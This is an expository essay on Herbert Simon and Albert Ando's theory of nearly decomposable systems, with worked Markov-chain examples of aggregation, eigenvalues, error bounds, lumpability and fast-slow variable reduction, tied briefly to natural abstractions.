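# Nearly Decomposable Systems and the Locality Argument for Natural Abstractions

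## Simon's account of nearly decomposable systems

A nearly decomposable system is a system whose variables fall into groups, called blocks or subsystems, with strong interactions inside each block and weak but non-zero interactions between blocks. The economists Albert Ando and Herbert Simon (1961) proved in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* that such a system behaves like a set of independent blocks combined with a small second system that has only one variable per block. Each of these aggregate variables is a single number that represents a whole block, such as the average temperature of a room. Once the blocks have settled internally, the aggregate variables are enough to predict how the whole system will change.

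Simon took the idea beyond economics in a lecture to the American Philosophical Society in April 1962. General systems theory was then gaining followers, who hoped to find laws common to physical, biological and social systems. In *The Architect of Complexity*, an introduction to the printed lecture, Simon A. Levin describes Herbert Simon as intrigued by this programme but cautious. Simon (1962) opened the lecture, *The Architecture of Complexity*, by doubting that such diverse systems would share any nontrivial properties and warning that analogies between them can mislead. He thought his theories might have "relevance" to other fields, but that "application" would be too strong a word.

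### Complex systems and hierarchies

Simon did not formally define a complex system, but he roughly meant one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. The whole is more than the sum of the parts only in a practical sense, because even someone who knew every part and every law of interaction would find it hard to work out what the whole does. A person can therefore believe that everything reduces to its parts in principle and still have to study wholes in practice.

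Simon's main claim was that complexity often takes the form of hierarchy. In his usage, a hierarchy consists of interrelated subsystems, each of which has subsystems of its own, and so on down to some lowest level. For example, organs are made of tissues, tissues are made of cells, and cells contain nuclei and mitochondria. The choice of lowest level is somewhat arbitrary. Physicists once treated atoms as elementary and later found that they have parts, while an astronomer may treat a whole star as elementary for some purposes. Simon wanted to know why scientists can treat something very complex as if it were simple, and near-decomposability is his answer.

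The word "hierarchy" usually suggests a chain of command, with a boss over each unit. Simon dropped that requirement and kept the term "formal hierarchy" for the narrower case. He remarked that even in a company the formal hierarchy exists only on paper, since employees deal with many people outside their line of authority. His broad definition also includes some things that nobody would ordinarily call hierarchies. A diamond qualifies because it consists of carbon atoms that have parts of their own, but it is a very "flat" hierarchy because one level holds an indefinitely large number of subsystems. Simon's theory mostly concerns systems that divide into a moderate number of parts at each level.

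This leaves the question of which things belong to the same part. In a cell the answer seems to be spatial, since a biologist picks out the organelles much like raisins in a cake. For social groups, Simon proposed recording who talks to whom and looking for clusters of dense interaction, wherever the members live. To cover both cases, he defined hierarchy by intensity of interaction and observed that in most physical and biological systems, things that interact strongly are also close together. The members of a block are therefore usually near each other, but the definition doesn't require it. He named nerve cells and telephone wires as exceptions because they allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances. The more a system relies on such channels, the less one can infer its blocks from its spatial layout.

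### The building

Simon's standard example, taken from the 1961 paper, is a building whose outside walls insulate it perfectly. The building has many rooms, and the walls between them insulate well but not perfectly. Partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles, and a thermometer hangs in every cubicle. At the start, temperatures vary widely between cubicles and between rooms.

Several hours later, the thermometers will show very little variation among the cubicles of any one room, though the rooms may still differ a good deal from one another. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building. The state in between, in which temperatures have evened out within each room but not between rooms, is a local equilibrium. During that period, one thermometer per room is enough.

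The coefficients of heat flow show where this behaviour comes from. Write r<sub>ij</sub> for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. The coefficient is zero if the cubicles share no wall, large if they share a partition inside one room, and small if the wall between them separates two rooms. Simon's illustration has three rooms, A, B and C, with three, two and three cubicles:

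| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A3** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **C1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **C2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
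| **C3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The 100s all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every entry outside them is 0, 1 or 2. Simon used ε (epsilon) for an upper bound on the entries outside the blocks, and described a matrix of this shape as nearly decomposable when ε is small. Listing the cubicles in a different order would make the blocks much harder to see, but the same grouping would still be there.

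We can calculate the two speeds from the table. Suppose every cubicle needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree. Let A1 start one degree too warm and A3 one degree too cool, with every other cubicle at the average. A1 loses heat to A2 at a rate of 100 and to B1 at a rate of 2, so the unevenness fades at a rate of about 102 per unit of time. Now let all of room A start one degree too warm and all of room C one degree too cool, with B at the average. The cubicles in A are equally warm, so they exchange no heat with each other and lose it only through the wall to room B. Each cubicle's coefficients across that wall add up to 2, so the difference between the rooms fades at a rate of 2, about fifty times more slowly. If unevenness inside a room takes an hour to die down, the difference between rooms takes about two days, which agrees with Simon's hours and days.

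### The two propositions

Simon summed up the theory in two propositions. The short-run behaviour of each block is approximately independent of the short-run behaviour of the others. In the long run, the behaviour of any one block depends on the others in "only an aggregate way". The 1961 paper contains the proof that a system with a nearly decomposable matrix has both properties.

The first proposition explains why each room in the building reaches nearly the temperature it would have reached alone, the average of its cubicles' starting temperatures, because little heat has crossed the room walls by then. The second is more surprising, because over several days a great deal of heat crosses those walls and the rooms influence one another heavily. But the cubicles within each room even out much faster than heat arrives from next door, so it hardly matters which cubicle of room A was hot at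 the start. Only room A's total heat, or equivalently its average temperature, has a lasting effect on room B.

Simon saw the same pattern at very different scales. Someone studying how two large molecules interact can generally ignore how each atomic nucleus in one affects each nucleus in the other, and someone studying relations between two nations does not have to follow every citizen's dealings with every foreigner. These examples are looser than the building, and Simon gave no measurements for them. He hoped the theory would cover such cases, but the proof covers only systems that fit the mathematical description.

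### Decomposable, nearly decomposable and neither

A gas can go from decomposable to nearly decomposable as its density increases. In a rare gas, the forces between molecules are negligible compared with the forces that hold each molecule together, so a physicist can treat the gas as decomposable, with each molecule as an independent block. As the gas grows denser, the forces between molecules are still weak but no longer negligible. The theory of perfect gases remains a good first approximation for a while, but treating the gas as nearly decomposable is more accurate. At the other extreme, almost every variable in a system is linked to almost every other with about equal strength. The variables in such a system cannot be grouped so that only weak links remain between the groups, so neither proposition applies.

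Terminology varies slightly between authors. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues and of Stochastic Models*, which applies the theory to computer systems, reserves "completely decomposable" for a matrix with zeros everywhere outside the diagonal squares. The rare gas is completely decomposable in this sense. In a "decomposable" matrix, the zeros need only lie below the squares, so one block may influence another without being influenced in return. Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, treated "nearly decomposable" as short for "nearly completely decomposable", which is the sense that matters here. By then he also defined the property by rates of interaction, which must be much higher within components than between them.

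How weak the links between blocks must be depends on how good an approximation one wants. Simon conceded that near-decomposability is a strong condition on a matrix and that vanishingly few of all thinkable systems meet it. He nevertheless held that such systems are far from rare in nature, and that evenly connected systems are unusual. His parable of two watchmakers offers a reason, which is that complex things form faster when they are built from stable parts. He also suspected that observers may overlook systems that are not nearly decomposable.

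Chemistry is one of Simon's better examples, because the strengths of chemical bonds come in well-separated sizes. A typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, and a hydrogen bond takes about 10. If ε is set just below the strength of a covalent bond, the blocks are molecules and the weaker bonds are the links between them. The economy fits less neatly. Simon pointed out that the large flows of materials run within and between particular industries, so a table of those flows looks nearly decomposable, but consumption has strong links to most of the other sectors. He proposed modifying the notion slightly to give consumption a special place.

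The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's lecture, agreed that complex systems have a hierarchical structure but thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that the connections which cut across the hierarchy matter less than the rest. He argued that these connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in general. The objection has some force, since the theorem concerns systems that a matrix of fixed coefficients can describe, and a small nonlinear link can have large consequences. It does not apply to cases like the building, where heat flow is close to linear. Simon's idea also remains in use. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to sociology and computer science, includes his nearly decomposable units as a characteristic of complex systems.

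### Markov chains, eigenvalues and relaxation

Much of the later theory uses the language of Markov chains, which are systems that move between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. Courtois restricted the theorems of Ando and Simon to this case and wrote the rule for how the system changes as x(t+1) = x(t)Q, where x(t) lists the probability of each state at time t and the matrix Q holds the transition probabilities.

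Two states are enough to show how such a chain behaves. Imagine a molecule that wanders between two rooms through a hole in the wall. In any given minute it crosses from left to right with probability 0.1 if it is on the left, and from right to left with probability 0.2 if it is on the right. Let L be the probability that the molecule is on the left. A minute later that probability is

0.9 × L + 0.2 × (1 − L) = 0.7 × L + 0.2.

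The equilibrium is L = 2/3, the value that stays the same from one minute to the next. If the molecule starts on the left, L begins at 1 and then goes to 0.9, 0.83 and 0.78. Its distance from 2/3 is multiplied by 0.7 every minute. That factor is an eigenvalue of the chain, and it equals 1 − a − b when the two crossing probabilities are a and b.

For an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1, the relaxation time is 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of steps it takes for the distance from equilibrium to fall to about a third of its starting size. Here it is 1/0.3, or a little over three minutes. If the hole is much smaller, so that the crossing probabilities drop to 0.001 and 0.002, the rooms are more weakly coupled and the molecule approaches equilibrium more slowly. The eigenvalue rises to 0.997 and the relaxation time to about 333 minutes, but the equilibrium is still 2/3 because it depends only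 on the ratio of the two probabilities. With the hole closed, the eigenvalue is exactly 1, and the molecule stays in the room where it began.

A chain with more states has more eigenvalues, and in well-behaved chains each belongs to its own pattern of departure from equilibrium. One pattern might be too much probability in the left half, and another too much in the first state and too little in the second. Any starting condition is a mixture of these patterns, and each shrinks by its own factor at every step. After twenty steps, a pattern with eigenvalue 0.7 has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its size, while one with eigenvalue 0.997 is still at 94 per cent. The building works the same way in continuous time. Over a hundredth of a time unit, the unevenness within room A shrinks to about 36 per cent of its size, but the difference between rooms A and C shrinks only to 98 per cent. In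 a nearly decomposable chain, differences inside blocks vanish quickly, while differences between blocks last much longer because their eigenvalues are close to 1.

In the 2020s, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth took up a closely related question. His *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* describes abstraction as keeping the information about a system that is relevant to things far away and throwing out the rest. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* does not mention Simon, but it is about whether the physical world in general is like the building, in that a few numbers are enough to capture everything about a system that matters at a distance. It also includes the conjecture that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same numbers.

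## The aggregation theorem for weakly coupled blocks

Ando and Simon proved that any linear system has two speeds, as the building does, if the links between its blocks are weak enough. The proof is easiest to follow in Courtois's version for Markov chains, x(t+1) = x(t)Q.

### One slow eigenvalue for each block

Courtois splits the transition matrix into two parts:

Q = Q* + εC

Q* describes the blocks without any links between them. Each block is a Markov chain in its own right, so a system that starts in one block stays there forever. The matrix C adds the links between blocks. Each row of C sums to 0, so the rows of Q still sum to 1. No entry of C exceeds 1 in absolute value, so ε sets the strength of the coupling.

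For example, suppose a system has four states, with A1 and A2 in block A and B1 and B2 in block B. At each step, it switches to the other state in its block with probability 0.25. From A1 it can also move to B1, and from B1 to A1, each with probability c. Otherwise it stays where it is.

| From | to A1 | to A2 | to B1 | to B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.75 − c | 0.25 | c | 0 |
| **A2** | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
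| **B1** | c | 0 | 0.75 − c | 0.25 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Q* is this table with c set to 0, and c plays the part of ε.

Every Markov chain has an eigenvalue of 1, because its equilibrium stays the same from one step to the next. In Q* each block is a separate chain with its own equilibrium, so the eigenvalue 1 occurs once per block. With the door closed, the example has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The two 0.5s mean that any deviation from equilibrium within a block halves at each step.

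The eigenvalues of a matrix change continuously with its entries, so a small ε moves the eigenvalues of Q* only a little. If there are N blocks, Q has N eigenvalues close to 1, and the others stay about as far below 1 as they were in Q*. One of the N is still exactly 1, because Q is a Markov chain and has an equilibrium for the whole system. The other N − 1 are just below 1 and correspond to the slow patterns.

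This count holds only if no block nearly splits in two. A block that did would have two eigenvalues near 1, and one number could not represent it for long. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, which extends the method from Markov chains to more general dynamic systems, also requires each subsystem to have one significant characteristic root (eigenvalue).

We can work out the eigenvalues of the example by hand. The two blocks are mirror images, so any pattern of departure from equilibrium is a mixture of patterns that are the same in both blocks and patterns that are opposite. If the pattern is the same in both, the flows through the door cancel and c has no effect. That leaves the eigenvalues of an isolated block, 1 and 0.5. For an opposite pattern, let u be the departure at A1 and w the departure at A2, with −u at B1 and −w at B2. One step later, the departure at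 A1 is

(0.75 − c)u + 0.25w − cu = (0.75 − 2c)u + 0.25w

and the departure at A2 is 0.25u + 0.75w. The pattern keeps its shape if both numbers are λ times what they were, which requires

(λ − 0.75 + 2c)(λ − 0.75) = 0.0625.

The solutions are λ = 0.75 − c ± √(c² + 0.0625). With c = 0 they are again 1 and 0.5. With c = 0.002 they are about 0.998 and 0.498, so the full set of eigenvalues is 1, 0.998, 0.5 and 0.498. Two of these are near 1, as expected for two blocks.

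### The state as a sum of decaying patterns

Courtois assumes that no two eigenvalues of Q coincide, which allows him to write the state at any time as a sum:

x(t) = π + Σ<sub>slow</sub> a<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub><sup>t</sup> v<sub>k</sub> + Σ<sub>fast</sub> a<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub><sup>t</sup> v<sub>k</sub>

π is the equilibrium of the whole system. Each v<sub>k</sub> is a pattern of departure from it, λ<sub>k</sub> is the eigenvalue of that pattern, and a<sub>k</sub> is the amount of the pattern in the starting condition. A system with n states and N blocks has N − 1 slow patterns and n − N fast ones. In the four-state example, the one slow pattern has too much probability in one block and too little in the other, and the other two patterns are fast.

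The two Simon-Ando theorems describe these patterns. One shows that sufficiently weak coupling brings every fast pattern of Q within any chosen tolerance of the matching pattern of Q*. The fast patterns of Q* are those of isolated blocks, so each block of the real system does almost exactly what it would do alone as long as the slow patterns have barely begun to decay.

The theorem about slow patterns is the one that justifies aggregate variables. If the coupling is weak enough, a slow pattern's entries within any one block are nearly proportional to that block's local equilibrium. A slow pattern can therefore change a block's total probability, but it hardly changes how the block divides that probability among its states. It also matters little which state of a block the system started in, because each state contributes nearly the same amounts to the slow patterns.

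The example shows how close "nearly proportional" is. In isolation, block A divides its probability equally between A1 and A2. In the exact slow pattern, the departure at A1 is 99.2 per cent of the departure at A2 when c = 0.002, and 92.3 per cent when c = 0.02. The departure is smaller at A1 because the block's surplus leaves through A1, and switches inside the block have to keep refilling it from A2. They keep up more easily when the coupling is weaker.

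Hartfiel's *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (1996) gives a later, qualitative proof that follows the powers of the matrix. Row i of the k-th power gives the probability of each state k steps after starting in state i. Hartfiel describes how the rows inside each diagonal block become almost identical after a rather short run of steps. Much later, all the blocks in the same column become multiples of one another. In the example with c = 0.002, the early change is visible after ten steps. A start in A1 gives probabilities of 0.494 and 0.495 for A1 and A2, and a start in A2 gives 0.495 and 0.498. The probabilities now barely depend on which state of block A the system started in, but about 99 per cent of the probability is still in block A.

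Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, presented the theorems to political scientists as a defence of specialised research. An economist who studies one country and gives only secondary attention to the rest of the world is treating a nearly decomposable system as decomposable, and the theorems give conditions under which that is safe. The proofs covered only linear systems, though Fisher had by then extended the main results to one class of nonlinear systems.

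### The four stages

Each pattern decays at its own speed, so the terms of the sum become negligible in order, fastest first. Ando and Simon used this order to divide the system's history into four stages, and Courtois marks the boundaries between them with three times, T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and T<sub>3</sub>.

During short-run dynamics, which lasts until T<sub>1</sub>, the fast patterns decay, the slow ones hardly change, and each block approaches its local equilibrium. During short-run equilibrium, from T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>2</sub>, the fast patterns have gone and the slow eigenvalues are so near 1 that their t-th powers are still close to 1, so little seems to happen. During long-run dynamics, from T<sub>2</sub> to T<sub>3</sub>, the slow patterns decay and the blocks exchange appreciable probability, but each block stays near its local equilibrium. After T<sub>3</sub>, the system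 is in long-run equilibrium and only π is left.

The table follows the four-state example through the stages, with c = 0.002 and a start in A1.

| Steps | Stage | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short-run dynamics | 0.748 | 0.250 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 10 | Short-run equilibrium | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 348 | Long-run dynamics | 0.374 | 0.375 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| 3,000 | Long-run equilibrium | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.249 |

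After 348 steps, a quarter of the probability has moved to block B, but A1 and A2 still have almost equal shares. After ten steps, block B holds only about 1 per cent of the probability, and B1 has noticeably more of it than B2 because new probability keeps entering through B1. The gap is about 0.002, which is tiny relative to the total probability but large relative to block B's share. The theorems limit errors relative to the total, so they guarantee little about the proportions inside a nearly empty block.

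The stages occur in this order because the three times depend differently on ε. T<sub>1</sub> depends on the interactions within the blocks and hardly at all on ε. T<sub>2</sub> can be made as late as needed by choosing a small enough ε, and T<sub>3</sub> grows without limit as ε goes to zero. In the example, cutting c to a tenth of its value would barely change the length of the first stage but would make the exchange between blocks take ten times longer.

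In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues apply the theorem to evolution and distinguish two simplifications that hold over different periods. A system is decomposable while one can follow each block without looking at the others, and aggregable while one number is enough to describe each block. During short-run dynamics the system is decomposable but not aggregable, because the details inside each block still matter. During short-run equilibrium it is both. Once the blocks begin to affect one another, it is still aggregable but no longer decomposable.

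### Deriving the aggregate matrix

During the later stages a small Markov chain with one state per block can stand in for the full one. Its aggregate variables are the block totals: x<sub>I</sub>(t) is the probability of being anywhere in block I. To find its transition probabilities, start with the exact chance that a system now in block I will be in block J at the next step:

q<sub>IJ</sub>(t) = Σ<sub>i in I</sub> [x<sub>i</sub>(t) / x<sub>I</sub>(t)] × Σ<sub>j in J</sub> q<sub>ij</sub>

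The inner sum is the chance of jumping from one particular state i to anywhere in J. The fraction in brackets is the share of block I's probability that sits on state i. These shares generally change over time, so block totals alone would not be enough to predict the next block totals. But from T<sub>1</sub> onwards the shares are close to those of the local equilibrium, which are fixed numbers v<sub>i</sub> that one can calculate from the block by itself. Putting them in gives

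q<sub>IJ</sub> = Σ<sub>i in I</sub> v<sub>i</sub> × Σ<sub>j in J</sub> q<sub>ij</sub>

which no longer depends on time. Courtois uses the resulting N-by-N matrix to find the long-run probability of each block, and then multiplies by v<sub>i</sub> to recover the probability of each state. For a chain with 100 blocks of 100 states, this replaces one system of 10,000 equations with 101 systems of 100.

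In the four-state example each v<sub>i</sub> is 0.5. Only A1 has a door, so the aggregate probability of crossing from A to B is 0.5 × c + 0.5 × 0 = c/2, and it is the same in the other direction. The result is a two-state chain like the molecule's, and its second eigenvalue is 1 − c. The exact value for the four-state chain is 0.75 − c + √(c² + 0.0625). The half-lives in the table are the number of steps an imbalance between the blocks takes to halve.

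| | c = 0.002 | c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact slow eigenvalue | 0.998008 | 0.980799 |
| Aggregate slow eigenvalue | 0.998000 | 0.980000 |
| Exact half-life (steps) | 347.6 | 35.8 |
| Aggregate half-life (steps) | 346.2 | 34.3 |

The aggregate model predicts decay that is too fast in both columns. It assumes that half of block A's surplus is always in A1, but the true share is a little less because A1 drains first. For small c the eigenvalue is off by about 2c², so a tenfold increase in c makes that error a hundred times larger. The half-life is off by a proportion of about 2c, or 0.4 per cent in one column and 4 per cent in the other. The fit gets worse as c approaches 0.25, the value for switches inside a block.

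### Several levels and one-way links

The blocks of one level can be the states of the next. Courtois describes a matrix in which four small squares hold the largest entries, medium-sized entries join the squares into two pairs, and the smallest entries link the pairs. It has two levels of aggregation, with four aggregate variables at the lower level and two at the upper. Each pair starts to move towards its own internal equilibrium when the small squares stop behaving as if they were independent. The separation between fast and slow has to hold at every level. The long-run probability of a single state is the probability of the largest block that contains it, multiplied by the share of each smaller block within the next larger one and by the state's share of the smallest block.

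An often reused matrix from Courtois has a mild form of this structure. It has eight states in blocks of three, two and three, and Dayar and Stewart print it in full in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*. From any state, the probability of leaving the block is at most 0.001 per step. Averaging over local equilibria gives an aggregate matrix with eigenvalues of 1, 0.9998 and 0.9985, which match the three largest eigenvalues of the full matrix to four decimal places. The full matrix's next eigenvalue is 0.75. The relaxation times are therefore about 4 steps inside the blocks, 660 steps between the first block of three and the block of two, and 5,000 steps between those two together and the last block. Over very long times, one could treat the system as two units instead of three.

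Ando and Simon's original theorem requires weak links between blocks in both directions. Ando and Fisher later extended it to nearly decomposable systems in the wider sense, where one block may strongly influence another as long as the influence coming back is weak. In the short run, one can ignore the weak feedback and treat the influence as one-way. In the long run, the feedback matters, but one can analyse it through aggregate variables that represent each block's short-run equilibrium.

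Fisher and Ando use the example of several arms races, each among its own set of countries, in which every government sets its stock of weapons in response to past stocks. Suppose one country also responds strongly to the weapons of a country in another race, while the countries in that other race hardly respond in return. This one link is enough to stop the system from being nearly completely decomposable, but the system still belongs to the wider class of nearly decomposable systems.

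### The size of the error

The theorems guarantee that any tolerance can be met if the coupling is weak enough, but a user of the method needs to know how large the error will be for a particular system. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) relates the accuracy to the maximum degree of coupling between blocks, the conditioning of the blocks (how sensitive their own solutions are to small changes), and how far each block is from being decomposable itself. It also derives a procedure for computing estimates to order ε². *Approximation of eigencharacteristics in nearly-completely decomposable stochastic systems* (Courtois and Louchard, 1976) studies how accurately the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the whole system can be expressed in terms of those of its blocks.

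The basic result is that the error in the aggregate solution is of order ε, so when the coupling is small, halving it roughly halves the error. Truffet restates the order-ε result in *Near Complete Decomposability* before developing a different way to bound the error.

The four-state example is too symmetrical to show this at equilibrium, because the exact and aggregate answers both put 0.25 on every state. Suppose we replace the two-way door with two one-way doors, one from A1 to B1 and one from B2 to A2, each with probability c. The aggregate method still gives 0.25 for every state. But probability now circulates, and A1 loses some through its exit, so its true equilibrium probability is 0.249 when c = 0.002 and 0.240 when c = 0.02. The error grows about tenfold when c does.

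The error after a finite number of steps is different from the error in the equilibrium. Michel and Siegle (2025), in *Formal error bounds for the state space reduction of Markov chains*, observe that few researchers have studied any formal bounds for cases where exact aggregation is impossible, and they give a simple bound on the error after k steps. Suppose we move the aggregate model forward one step and then spread each block's probability over its states, or instead spread first and then move the full chain forward one step. The largest total difference between the two results for any block is the mismatch per step. If the aggregate model is itself a Markov chain, the total error after k steps is at most the initial error plus k times the mismatch.

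In the four-state example with the two-way door, the mismatch is exactly c. Suppose c = 0.002 and the system starts with its probability split evenly between A1 and A2, so the initial error is zero. After ten steps, the bound is 0.02 and the actual error, summed over the four states, is about 0.004. After 348 steps, the bound has risen to 0.70, too large to be useful, while the actual error has fallen to about 0.002.

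Michel and Siegle show that the bound cannot be tightened in general, because the error of some chains reaches it. In this example, the bound is loose because the blocks are weakly coupled. The aggregate model's main error is a slightly wrong split between A1 and A2, and fast switching inside the block keeps correcting it, so it does not accumulate. The bound does not distinguish fast patterns from slow ones, so it does not account for this correction. It is still useful over short periods, and it also applies to chains without weakly coupled blocks.

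### Aggregation without error

Some chains allow aggregation with no error at all. A chain is lumpable, in the definition that Dayar and Stewart use, if every state in a block has the same total probability of moving to any given other block. The block totals then form a Markov chain of their own from the very first step, with no need to wait for local equilibrium, because it makes no difference to the other blocks which state of the block the system is in. Their illustration has four states:

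| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **2** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **3** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **4** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose states 1 and 3 form one group and states 2 and 4 form another. The chance of moving to the second group is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 from state 1 and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 from state 3. The chance of moving to the first group is 0.7 from either state 2 or state 4. A two-state chain with crossing probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 therefore describes movement between the groups exactly.

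The groups in this chain are strongly coupled, since the system leaves them all the time. A single variable per group can be justified either by symmetry in the links between groups, which gives lumpability, or by the weakness of those links, which gives near-decomposability. The four-state example with a door is nearly decomposable but not lumpable, because A1 can cross and A2 can't. If A2 also has a door to B2, and the probability of crossing at each door is c/2, the example becomes lumpable and its slow eigenvalue is exactly 1 − c, however large c is.

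Dayar and Stewart expect only a small percentage of the Markov chains in real applications to be lumpable, but they show that every nearly completely decomposable chain is almost lumpable. They subtract a small amount from some of the crossing probabilities so that the remainder meets the condition for lumpability, and collect the subtracted amounts in one extra state. The resulting small chain gives upper and lower bounds on the long-run probability of each block, though in general these bounds are not tight. For Courtois's eight-state matrix, no amount removed exceeds 0.0006, and none of the removed transitions leads into the last of the three blocks, so they can find that block's probability exactly.

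Exactness is also possible without sorting the states into groups. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (Sonnentag, 2025) drops the requirement that the reduced system be a Markov chain and looks for any smaller linear system that reproduces the original probabilities. Any error-free reduction the method finds is the smallest possible. But a variable in the reduced system may mix all the original states, so it may be harder to interpret than one that stands for a room or a molecule.

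### Conditions on the blocks and the choice of weights

How much coupling the theorem allows depends on the entries inside every block. In the four-state example, c = 0.002 is very small compared with switching probabilities of 0.25. If c stays the same but the probability of switching between B1 and B2 falls to 0.001, a system in B1 is twice as likely to leave for block A as to reach B2. Block B then exchanges probability with A faster than it can settle internally. The separation that the theorem needs no longer holds, although block A is unchanged and the same c previously gave a half-life accurate to 0.4 per cent.

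Shpak and colleagues test for this by requiring the lowest rate of transitions inside any block to be much larger than the highest rate of transitions out of any block. Courtois requires the long-run chance of staying in a block, which he calls its cohesiveness, to be close to 1 for every block. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, object that such conditions are global, because escape from any group has to take longer than settling inside every group, and each state has to belong to exactly one group. They see little reason for this uniformity to arise by itself in a large, varied network, and propose a local measure that can be applied to one group at a time.

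The objection is fair for networks in which some groups settle in minutes and others in months. It matters less if one only wants a description at a particular time. A group that settles slowly can often be split into smaller blocks, which adds aggregate variables, and the remaining blocks may then satisfy the condition. Splitting does not help with states that exchange probability with several groups at similar rates.

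The aggregate matrix also depends on how the states within each block are weighted. Shpak and colleagues compare the Simon-Ando matrix with the one that minimises the squared error in predicting the next values of the aggregate variables, over all conditions the system might be in. For block totals, that least-squares matrix weights every state in a block equally, while the Simon-Ando matrix uses the local equilibrium. The two agree if the local equilibrium is uniform, as in the four-state example, but not in general. If a block spends 90 per cent of its time in one state and 10 per cent in another, and only the rarer state has an exit, with probability c, the Simon-Ando matrix gives a crossing probability of 0.1c and the least-squares matrix gives 0.5c. The least-squares value is five times too high once the block has reached local equilibrium, though equal weights may be the better guess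 before then.

Their numerical test shows how much this can matter. In their model of evolution, a population moves by mutation among genotypes that form two blocks. One block has a sharp peak, where the fittest genotype of all has very unfit neighbours. The other is more like a plateau, where the best genotype is 1 per cent less fit than the peak but its neighbours are nearly as good. At a mutation rate of 0.1, the population ends up mostly on the plateau. The least-squares matrix wrongly predicts that it ends up on the peak. The Simon-Ando matrix correctly predicts the plateau, but the match is poor, with a mean-square error of nearly 0.2, because mutation couples the two blocks too strongly. At a rate of 0.001, the population stays on the peak and both matrices predict this well, with a Simon-Ando error of around a thousandth. Shpak and colleagues also found fitness landscapes, presumably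 far from nearly decomposable, where the least-squares matrix gave reasonable estimates and the Simon-Ando matrix failed.

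## Fast variables that follow slow ones

Ando and Simon's theorem applies to linear systems in which weak links between blocks make some variables slow. Slow variables can also simplify nonlinear systems and systems without blocks. If some variables change much faster than the rest, they soon settle at values that depend on the slow ones. The slow variables are then enough to predict what happens next. Physicists call removing the fast variables this way adiabatic elimination, and biochemists call it the quasi-steady-state approximation.

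### Solving for the fast variables

Write x for the slow variables and y for the fast ones, and suppose they obey

dx/dt = f(x, y)

ε dy/dt = g(x, y)

where ε is a small positive number, the ratio of the fast timescale to the slow one. The second equation makes y change at a rate of g/ε, which is large unless g is close to zero. While x has barely moved, y therefore runs to a point where g(x, y) = 0. Solving that equation for y gives a function y = h(x), and substituting it into the first equation leaves

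dx/dt = f(x, h(x))

which contains only slow variables. The equation g = 0 does not always have a solution that one can write down, as *Format-Preserving Reduction of Canonical Nonlinear Models* points out, but a computer can still solve it numerically.

The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* include an example with an exact solution. Let dx/dt = 1 and ε dy/dt = −y + sin x, so that h(x) = sin x. Any initial gap between y and sin x shrinks by the factor e<sup>−t/ε</sup>. If ε = 0.05, the gap falls to a twentieth of its size in 0.15 time units. After that, y trails the moving curve by about ε time units, so it stays within about 0.05 of sin x but doesn't settle on it.

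### What Tikhonov's and Fenichel's theorems guarantee

Tikhonov's theorem gives conditions under which other systems behave like this example. The main one is stability. With x held fixed, the fast variables must return to h(x) after a small disturbance, and the return must not become arbitrarily slow anywhere in the region of interest. In continuous time an eigenvalue is a rate of growth, so a pattern decays if its eigenvalue is negative. An eigenvalue near 0 means slow decay, as an eigenvalue near 1 does for a Markov chain. The theorem requires every eigenvalue of the fast variables to have a real part below some fixed negative number.

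If y also starts close enough to h(x), it comes within a distance of order ε in a time of order ε log(1/ε), and it stays that close while the system remains in the region. The reduced equation then predicts x with an error of order ε over times of order 1. The guarantee weakens over longer times because the error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with time. If g = 0 has several stable solutions for the same x, the correct reduced equation depends on which of them y started near.

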